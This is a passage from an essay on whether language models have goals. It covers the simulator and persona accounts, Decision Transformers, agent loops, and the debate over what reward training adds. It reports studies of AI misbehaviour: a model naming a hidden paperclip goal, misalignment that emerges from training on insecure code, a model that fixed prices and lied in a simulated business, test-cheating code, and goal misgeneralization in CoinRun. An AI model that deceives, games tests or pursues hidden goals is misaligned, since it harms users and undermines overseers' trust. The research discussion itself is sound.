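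A simple probe of the network's internal state five statements into an article identified the kind of author 98% of the time. This is about as well as any method could do if the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, because an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing all five statements from the same set. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time. The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but people can make it act like an author who has them.

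Andreas also collected evidence from models of real text. A network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing their star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews 92% of the time, and researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. When researchers changed another model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. These results, like those from altering discs in Othello-GPT, show that the models use their representations to produce their output.

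The evidence about desires is weaker, although desires matter most here. It comes from testing a model on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the questions. Andreas takes this as evidence that the model can simulate an author who aims to tell the truth. But nobody altered an internal representation of that aim, and a model might do equally well by learning which answers tend to appear in professors' writing. Andreas accepts that the experiments found only narrow representations that are useful for particular tasks.

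### The simulator account

In 2022, some AI safety researchers began to describe language models as simulators. On this account, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the things those laws govern. The laws of physics apply to both a falling stone and a climber, but only the climber has a goal. Similarly, one model can write both a burglar's plan and a detective's without having the goal that either plan succeeds.

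A base language model is not an agent, but a character it writes may behave like one by making plans and revising them when they fail. A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily write more capable characters, since it can also portray a foolish character more convincingly. But it can write a more capable schemer, so a model with no goals of its own isn't necessarily safe to use.

Critics think the comparison suggests too much. Beth Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that it adds much to saying that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives a case that this plainer description explains better. When a prompt asks for a review, by someone known for honesty, of an invented film, the model writes the review. An accurate simulation of an honest person would say they had never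 heard of the film. A predictor is unlikely to produce that answer, because a heading that announces a film review is usually followed by one.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* makes two further objections. The first is that a model doesn't simulate one particular person, because the text so far usually fits many possible authors. A chess beginner or a grandmaster could write a comment that begins "In this position I would", so the model's probabilities have to cover both.

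The other objection is that a system can predict well and still be bad at producing plausible text. Suppose a model reads a 1,000-word proof and predicts all but five of the words almost perfectly. Its average loss is low, but those five words may contain the ideas. While reading, the model sees the correct word after each failed prediction and can carry on from there. To write its own proof, it has to come up with the ideas itself, and one bad guess may ruin everything after it.

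These are good reasons not to take the word "simulation" literally, but they are weaker objections to the distinction between the model and its characters. A commenter on *two problems with simulators as a frame* defends the account because it makes this distinction, pointing out that talking only about "prediction" leads people to ask whether the model is an agent that wants to minimise its prediction loss.

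### The assistant as a character

A chatbot is a language model that continues a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The assistant is therefore also a character, and developers had to invent it. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that they left it badly underspecified. According to one reader's summary, models filled the gap partly with whatever people say about language models.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In one example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. Making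 paperclips is the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, so the model apparently took it from stories about AI.

The same idea explains why models trained to write insecure code when nobody asked for it may also start expressing a desire to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest that training shifts the assistant towards the kind of person who would give that response. Somebody who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is probably malicious, while somebody who writes them on request is only following instructions.

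*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reports a related view, on which role-play is the source of much of a chatbot's apparent goal-directedness. It is harder to say whether role-play is the source of all of it. Marks and colleagues describe three main possibilities:

- The model has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant to serve them. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.
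- The model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims, so that any goals belong to the character.
- A simple mechanism chooses which character to run. Suppose developers train a model to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system still misleads the user.

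Some evidence counts against the existence of a shoggoth, a hidden agent with goals of its own. Such an agent would presumably show some sign of its goals outside dialogues, but these signs are rare. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

A model trained as an assistant can favour outcomes the assistant would like, even when it is predicting a user's words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant that the assistant would get a probability problem about dice, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the result that led to the preferred task across many variants of the test, while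 the base model it came from usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. A pure predictor would have no reason to favour either side of a fair coin.

Marks and colleagues say this is inconclusive, because the model itself may have acquired preferences or the assistant's traits may have spread to other text. In either case, the comparison with the base model suggests that the preference came from later training and not from prediction alone.

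Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary acknowledges doubts about whether later training also creates goals that belong to no character, and whether longer training will make models less like characters. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives a reason to take both doubts seriously. A model that reasons at length may produce several answers, compare them and choose the best, and the machinery for this has little to do with personality. *Simulators vs Agents* describes real systems as blends of tool, agent and simulator, in proportions that depend on how people build them.

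### Asking for a record of success

A predictor that imitates people reproduces their failures along with their successes. It can do better if someone asks it to continue a record that ends well.

Suppose people choose between two actions, A and B. They take A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but A succeeds only 10% of the time, while B succeeds 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 records, 900 show A and 100 show B, with 90 successes for each. A predictor that only imitates people will succeed 18% of the time, as they do.

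Now tell the predictor that the record it is continuing is a success. Bayes' rule gives the probability of B:

$$P(B \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(B)\,P(\text{success} \mid B)}{P(\text{success})} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.18} = 0.5$$

The predictor therefore picks B half the time. Its success rate is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, which is far better than 18%, but a maximiser would always choose B and succeed 90% of the time. The predictor falls short because it predicts what successful people did, and many of them took the worse action and got lucky.

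Repeating the procedure closes most of the gap. If developers train a new predictor on the records this one produces and again ask for success, the new predictor picks B 90% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. A third round raises the success rate to 89%. Each round multiplies the odds of picking B by nine, so a series of predictors can approach the behaviour of a maximiser, although each learned only to predict.

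Two things can go wrong even with perfect prediction. First, the predictor conditions on reported outcomes, which may be false. If people report a tenth of their failures as successes, the records contain many more false successes for A than for B. A predictor asked for a success then picks B only about 35% of the time and actually succeeds about 38% of the time instead of 50%.

The second is luck. Suppose one action always pays $5, and another pays $10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers end up with $10, so a predictor asked to fill in the action in a record that ends with $10 will always gamble. It will earn $1 on average, when it could have had $5 every time.

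The Professor Smith prompt may have worked similarly, since it described an author whose answers are more likely to be true.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned conditioning on success into an algorithm. It learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts at a task and works as follows:

1. For each step of each attempt, calculate the return-to-go, meaning the total reward still to come. If the rewards were 3, −1 and 5, the returns-to-go are 7, 4 and 5.
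2. Write each attempt as a sequence in which every step has a return-to-go, a state and an action.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence.
4. To use the network, give it a starting state and a desired total reward. A program carries out the action it predicts, subtracts the reward received from the target, and asks for the next action.

The network isn't trained to get a high reward. It learns from bad attempts as well as good ones, because the bad ones are examples of what people or programs do before they score badly.

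One test used a game with three rooms. The first has a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. The agent gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. Random play succeeds about 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a standard reinforcement learning method and 1.6% for plain imitation.

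Conditioning helps far more here than in the example with A and B because every success in this game includes picking up the key. In the A and B example, half the successes came from the worse action.

In this game, an imitator trained only on the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1%. On simulated robots, where data were plentiful, copying the best tenth of the data also matched the Decision Transformer on average. Learning from failures helped more when data were scarce. Atari scores are scaled so that a professional player scores 100. On a small sample of play from Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 268, while an imitator trained on the best tenth scored 29. On another Atari game, Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored 15, while the reinforcement learning method scored 104.

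Chen and colleagues also varied the target, the score they requested from the network. The score it obtained rose and fell with the target, and in some games matched it almost perfectly. The target is therefore a represented goal, but it is part of the input, and the same weights can be directed toward a mediocre score as readily as a high one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies "trajectory stitching" as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Suppose one recorded driver takes a fast road to a bridge and then gets lost, while another reaches the bridge slowly and then takes a fast road to the coast. A learner that estimates how good it is to be at the bridge can combine the two fast halves. A Decision Transformer may fail to, because no recorded driver got from the start to the coast that quickly. Later variants such as Elastic DT are designed to fix this.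 Chen and colleagues suggested addressing the problem with luck by conditioning on a distribution of returns instead of a single total.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

The Decision Transformer needs a program to carry out its actions and report the results back to it. Developers use a similar loop to turn a language model into what they call an agent.

Suppose a user wants software that passes ten tests. A program gives the model this request, a list of available commands and a record of everything done so far. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the record, and the model continues the longer record. If seven tests pass, a plausible next entry is an attempt to make the other three pass. If somebody has moved a file, a plausible next entry is a search for it.

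In the loop, a base model's predictions change the text that comes next, which they never did in training, as well as files, bank balances or anything else the commands can reach. The system as a whole can then be goal-directed even if training never rewarded the model for reaching any outcome, because the system adapts when tests fail or files have been moved.

The goal may be in the prompt. If the user replaces "make the tests pass" with "find out why the tests are slow", the same model and program will do something else. Such a goal is easy to read and change, and it disappears when the record ends.

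The goal may also be in the program that calls the model. Suppose each of the model's attempts at writing some software has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and the program requests 20 attempts, tests each one and keeps one that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will pass 88% of the time. The model and program together are searching for software that passes the tests, even if the prompt never mentions the tests.

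Or the goal may be stored in the weights, in which case it persists across different prompts and programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference about the coin toss may be a mild example. This kind of goal is the hardest to find and the most worrying, because every copy of the model has it and rewriting the prompt may not remove it.

A goal in the prompt can lead to behaviour that nobody requested. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, although the prompt didn't mention lying. Business people in books and news reports sometimes lie for profit, so the model may have been imitating them. But it had also been trained on more than prediction, so the example doesn't show that prediction alone caused the behaviour.

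A base model in a loop will also differ from a real maximiser when things go badly. After a series of clumsy mistakes, a maximiser would look for a better approach, whereas an accurate model should predict more mistakes, because that is how such records usually continue. The model therefore pursues the goal only while the record looks like the work of somebody who would succeed.

### Planning a line of verse

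A loop can produce plans that extend over many steps, but a model may also plan within a single sentence. Rofin and colleagues found no good evidence that Gemma 2 plans a few words ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did find good evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when the model wrote rhyming verse.

In the main example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though that didn't rhyme.

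This is much stronger evidence than a finished rhyme, which a model could also produce by writing freely and looking for a rhyming word at the end. The model selected a later word first and then used it to choose the earlier ones. By the definition used here, the later word was a represented goal, and the altered lines show that changing it changes the words leading up to it.

Training on text prediction can favor this ability. Poets often choose the rhyme before finishing the line, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will better predict the words that lead up to it. The model's plan can therefore begin as a prediction of the poet's plan. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained as an assistant, and the experiment doesn't show which kind of training produced the planning.

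Planning a sentence amounts to having a goal, but only a small and temporary one. When a model plans a rhyme, the goal is a word that it will write within a line, and money or computing power would not help it do so. Evidence of this planning shows that a model can organise its output around a later outcome, but not that it has any lasting aim in the world.

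## What reward training adds to a trained predictor

It is unclear which kind of training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan its rhymes, and the same is true of almost everything today's strongest language models can do. Developers first train these models to predict text, then usually to imitate good example answers, and then train them on reward.

In the reward stage, unlike in prediction training, the model writes the text itself, so an early word can affect the score by changing everything that follows. If most of these models' abilities came from the reward stage, they would be good evidence that intelligence comes from pursuing goals, but if most came from prediction, reward would mainly direct abilities the model already had.

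### Training on human approval

One kind of reward comes from people's judgements. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually works like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones usually score higher.
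4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only reliable about answers like those that people have judged. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

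- $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from.
- $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, averaged over the answers the model gives.
- $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the model's answers.
- $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Suppose good answers score 1, bad ones score 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that gave good answers 2% of the time before training will give them 75% of the time afterward. But if only one in a million of its answers was good before training, only about one in 7,000 will be good afterward.

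In this idealised form, reward only reweights answers that the predictor could already give. But a real network can't adjust each answer separately. Training it on one request also changes its answers to others, so it could learn something new.

### Training on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so training doesn't need a reward model. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits this kind of reward with making reinforcement learning central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

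The most common method, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below. The method usually also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts a little more likely and every token of the wrong ones a little less likely. A model can therefore learn to write a rough calculation first, only because attempts that begin that way tend to be correct.

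If all eight attempts fail, none of them is better than average and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give no signal. The box with 20 switches had the same problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will succeed at least once in about 15% of its groups of eight attempts, but a model that solves it once in a million attempts will succeed in only about one group in 125,000. So reward training works on language models largely because prediction has already made success fairly common.

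In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to a base model without first training it on worked examples. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began to stop partway through a solution, identify a mistake and try again. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies on its own.

### Does reward create abilities or make them reliable?

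*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) names the two sides of the dispute that followed. On the sharpening view, reward training only makes a base model produce its existing solutions more often. On the creation view, it can also produce skills the base model lacked.

The main evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reward training, giving each model many attempts at every problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

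The reward-trained models were clearly better than the base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

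Yue and colleagues also found that base models with no reward training sometimes wrote long solutions in which they reflected on their own work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habit of correcting itself may therefore be something its base model already did occasionally.

Some simple arithmetic explains why the curves cross. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

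If the success rate on each attempt is $p = 0.02$, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k = 256$ attempts is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. Suppose reward training raises the success rate on one such problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on another. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

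With so many attempts, a base model could succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

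Unlike reward training, imitation widened the range of problems these models could solve. A small model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reward training, so the result doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's extra ability came from.

#### Agents, physics and longer answers

Reward training might matter more for agents, since base models have read few records of software tools being used step by step. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of models and three sets of tasks, including shopping on a simulated website. It gave the base models a simple program that explained the task and tolerated badly formatted commands.

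Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 attempted each shopping task 128 times before post-training (all the training after the prediction stage) and 128 times afterwards. Post-training made the model more consistent in both success and failure. The share of tasks it solved every time rose from 0% to 26%, while the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%. Larger base models, which have had no post-training, needed fewer attempts to overtake their trained versions in the share of tasks solved at least once. The largest Gemma needed about three, while the smallest still hadn't overtaken its trained version after 128.

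This comparison puts the trained models at some disadvantage, because Oh and colleagues switched off the models' long reasoning before answering in the main tests, and developers use reward training largely to improve that reasoning. Post-training also includes other methods, so reward may not have caused all the losses. Still, if a base model can complete the shopping task within 128 attempts, it must have learned most of what the task requires without any reward for shopping.

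In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 reward-trained models with the models they came from and found two main sources of improvement. Some learned to finish their answers within the length limit, and others made fewer mistakes in the answers they finished. On problems where a tight limit gave the trained models an advantage, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With a limit 16 times as long, the starting models reached 80%. Problems that only the trained models could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score.

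Yang's starting models were already reasoning models, and many had learned by imitating solutions from a reward-trained model. The study is therefore good evidence that a second round of reward training adds little, but weaker evidence about what reward training adds to a pure predictor. Recent base models have probably been trained on a good deal of text by reward-trained chatbots, so comparisons with them don't fully isolate the effect of reward training either.

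Two other studies mostly support sharpening. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reward training changed how often a model chose each of its existing strategies. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

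#### Why reliability can amount to a new ability

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has some of the knowledge it needs. But someone who asks it for 256 answers gets only about five correct ones, and may be unable to identify them without an automatic checker. In that case the base model is nearly useless for the problem, while a model that succeeds 90% of the time is still useful.

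The number of attempts is also arbitrary. A base model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof. Whether it "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts we allow.

Making a model more reliable on short problems can also let it solve long ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time. It will solve a 10-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts and a 20-step problem about once in a million. If reward training on the shorter problem raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve the longer one 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve and learn from a problem that was practically impossible before. This seems to me the main reason not to call the effect of reward training "merely sharpening".

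### When reward training builds something new

The training text of a real language model is too large to search for every skill, so several groups trained small models on artificial problems, where they knew exactly what each model had seen.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters to predict solutions to arithmetic puzzles of 2 to 10 steps. They then trained copies of it with reward on puzzles of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

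On puzzles of 2 to 10 steps, reward training raised success on a single attempt but not within 128 attempts, as the sharpening view predicts. But after reward training on puzzles of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model occasionally solved, the model solved up to 42% more of the longer puzzles within 128 attempts. This training even helped with puzzles of 15 to 20 steps, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training puzzles were much too hard.

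Zhang and colleagues also changed the stories around the puzzles, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reward training enabled the model to apply its skills to a new kind of story if 1% of the prediction data had contained simple puzzles with that kind of story, but not if the proportion was 0.1% or zero.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues conclude that language models can learn new skills through reward by combining old ones. The models had to predict the result of transforming a string of letters. A model might know how to reverse a string and how to double each letter, for example, but still have to learn to do one after the other.

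*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result with a small artificial language. The model first learned to predict single rewriting steps, then received a reward only for correct final answers. It learned to solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts helped only at first, so learning from failures may also have been important.

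In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could already do each part of a problem, but it learned from reward training to chain three to five parts together only if it had already imitated some solutions with two parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all. *Select and Improve* notes that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

Both results make sense if the effect of reward training depends on how often the model already succeeds by accident. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues along these lines that there is no general answer to whether RL creates new capabilities. In its experiments, reward helped only when the model could already reach some complete solutions, and knowing all the separate parts was not always enough.

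I think the evidence favours a qualified version of the creation view. Reward training can combine abilities learned through prediction into new skills, and repeated rounds of slightly harder problems could in principle extend those skills a great deal. But on familiar mathematics and programming, most of the measured gain in open models has been in reliability. All these experiments used models with at most about 35 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how much the leading models gain from their far longer reward training.

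### Learning without human data

Silver and Sutton don't think training on human text should come first. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that the next generation of agents will learn mainly from data they generate by acting. They expect these agents to have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, to act through sensors and software as well as dialogue, and to plan with their own models of what their actions cause.

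"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that reward should come from the results of an agent's actions. A person who approves a cake recipe without tasting the cake is guessing how good it is, and an agent trained on such guesses can't discover a good recipe that its judges don't appreciate. A health assistant's reward could instead be based on the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and the reward for an agent that looks for new materials could be based on their measured strength.

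Silver and Sutton suggest again that a single reward may be enough for broadly capable intelligence, but they recognize that an agent devoted to one measurement wouldn't do what its users want. They therefore propose a network that turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of measurements, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Training would then depend on human approval again, though users would now give it after seeing the results. Their feedback would also have to prevent the assistant from improving the measurements without improving fitness, for example by suggesting that users shake their phones to raise their step counts.

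#### How far reward alone has come

Silver and Sutton list successes for reinforcement learning in simulators, including Go, chess, poker, Stratego, Atari games, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo. Some of these programs learned from more than the reward for winning. DeepMind's StarCraft program began by imitating recorded human games. OpenAI's Dota program started from random play, but its designers added rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold.

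Dota is a fairly rich environment, with teammates, hidden information and games that last most of an hour, but it doesn't require a player to read, and the program that mastered it could only play Dota. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulations with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. So four years after *Reward is enough*, two of the most committed supporters of its conjecture could not point to an agent that had confirmed it.

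Their best recent example is AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated about a hundred million more by trial and error. This is an excellent case for adding experience to human data, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could do without the human data.

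#### Two companies

Silver has since left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and had hired several of Silver's former colleagues by September.

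The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* reported that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap at the time of the investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives November 2027 as its median date for Ineffable's first public result, and a 51% chance that Ineffable's first headline result will be in games or simulated environments.

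Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton's criticism goes further than Silver's plan because it covers the learning methods as well as the data. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the founders' "big world hypothesis", that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. An agent must therefore keep learning while it acts. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab aims to build an agent that does this on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

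If Ineffable Intelligence built a generally capable agent without any human data, that would confirm the conjecture in *Reward is enough*. So far, these companies are evidence only of what their founders and investors believe.

### Can a system that began by imitating go beyond its data?

Silver and Sutton repeat the objection from *Reward is enough* that an imitator is limited by its data, and argue that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They also worry that an imitator will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and people corrected such explanations only by testing their ideas against the world.

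Imitators can exceed their teachers in one sense, by averaging out their individual mistakes. Suppose 101 doctors each judge whether a mole is cancerous, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A system that accurately predicts their judgements and reports the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. Real doctors share many of their mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller, and averaging cannot correct a mistake that they all make.

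Discovery is a harder test. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checkable version and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. No human text contained this proof, so a system that starts by imitating people can discover things they don't know.

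That result counts against Sutton's view that human text is a bad place to start, at least in mathematics. But OpenAI's leading models combine prediction with reward training, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone could have found the proof. According to The Decoder, Sutton argued in June that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. A pure predictor has this weakness, but reward training partly corrects it, and an external proof checker can evaluate the outputs.

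The comparisons between base and reward-trained models suggest that learning to predict text gives a model some chance of writing a correct solution, and that a checker or a reward then picks that solution out. Silver and Sutton are therefore probably right that a system needs some check on what is true beyond what people have written. Their argument is weaker if they conclude that the system should not learn from human writing at all.

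### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

People often say that a reward-trained system "wants reward". Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow from the training. The usual methods for language models change the network roughly according to this rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them.
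- $a$ is the action the network took in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gave to that action.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes this action more likely.
- $A$ is how much better than expected the result was, such as the 0.75 for a correct attempt in the earlier example.
- $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each step.

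Reward enters this rule only through $A$, which determines how strongly training reinforces an action. The network doesn't have to receive $A$ as an input or predict it. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action, even if they have nothing to do with reward.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If developers rewarded a robot for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward signal over the pizza, while a robot that had learned to like pizza would choose the pizza. Both robots would have behaved identically throughout training. Reward is the training objective for both, but only the reward optimizer might have it as a represented goal.

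Turner later limited the claim to methods like the one above, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. People also plan ahead for things they expect to enjoy.

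Developers train language models with methods of the kind Turner describes, but the models' training data includes a great deal about reward training, and the models can reason at length before they act. A language model could therefore work out how its answers will be scored and choose them accordingly. The training rule doesn't settle whether a particular model does this, so experiments are needed to find out.

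A model that cheats on a programming task by writing the expected test results directly into its program may be seeking reward, or it may just have learned to make tests pass. To find out which, one would have to offer it a choice between passing the tests and getting the reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues did a similar experiment with a simpler agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained it on many levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging skilfully. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely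 to run past it.

The agent kept its abilities but used them for something its designers never rewarded. "It is trying to reach the end of the level" predicts its behaviour better than "it is trying to get the coin" or "it is trying to get reward". This is an attributed goal. The experiment doesn't establish that the agent represented the end of the level, because a habit of moving right would have looked much the same.

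This means that designers can't infer a system's goal from the reward they gave it, but it doesn't count against the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Designers can't do so even with agents that plan for reward, if the agents have to learn from experience what is rewarding. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin and the end of the level predicted reward equally well. A planner trained on those levels could also have run past the coin because it wrongly expected the reward to be at the end.

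## Learning from curiosity and surprise

An **intrinsic reward** comes from the agent's own learning or surprise rather than from success at an outside task, such as reaching the coin in CoinRun, winning at Go or gaining a user's approval. A curious agent has this kind of reward and learns largely by predicting, as a language model does. But a language model doesn't choose the text it is trained on, whereas a curious agent's actions help determine what it sees next, and it has to decide what to do without being given a task.

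### Rewarding error and rewarding improvement

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes two ways to calculate such a reward. In one, from 1990, Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what an agent would sense next and rewarded the agent in proportion to the network's error. Suppose the agent knocks over a tower of blocks. At first the network can't predict where the blocks will land, so the agent gets a reward. After enough towers the network can predict this, and the agent has to look for something else to get a reward. The method assumes that a large error means there is something to learn.

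In 1991 Schmidhuber gave up that assumption and rewarded improvements in the predictions. If we measure errors with the same loss as for language models, the two rewards are

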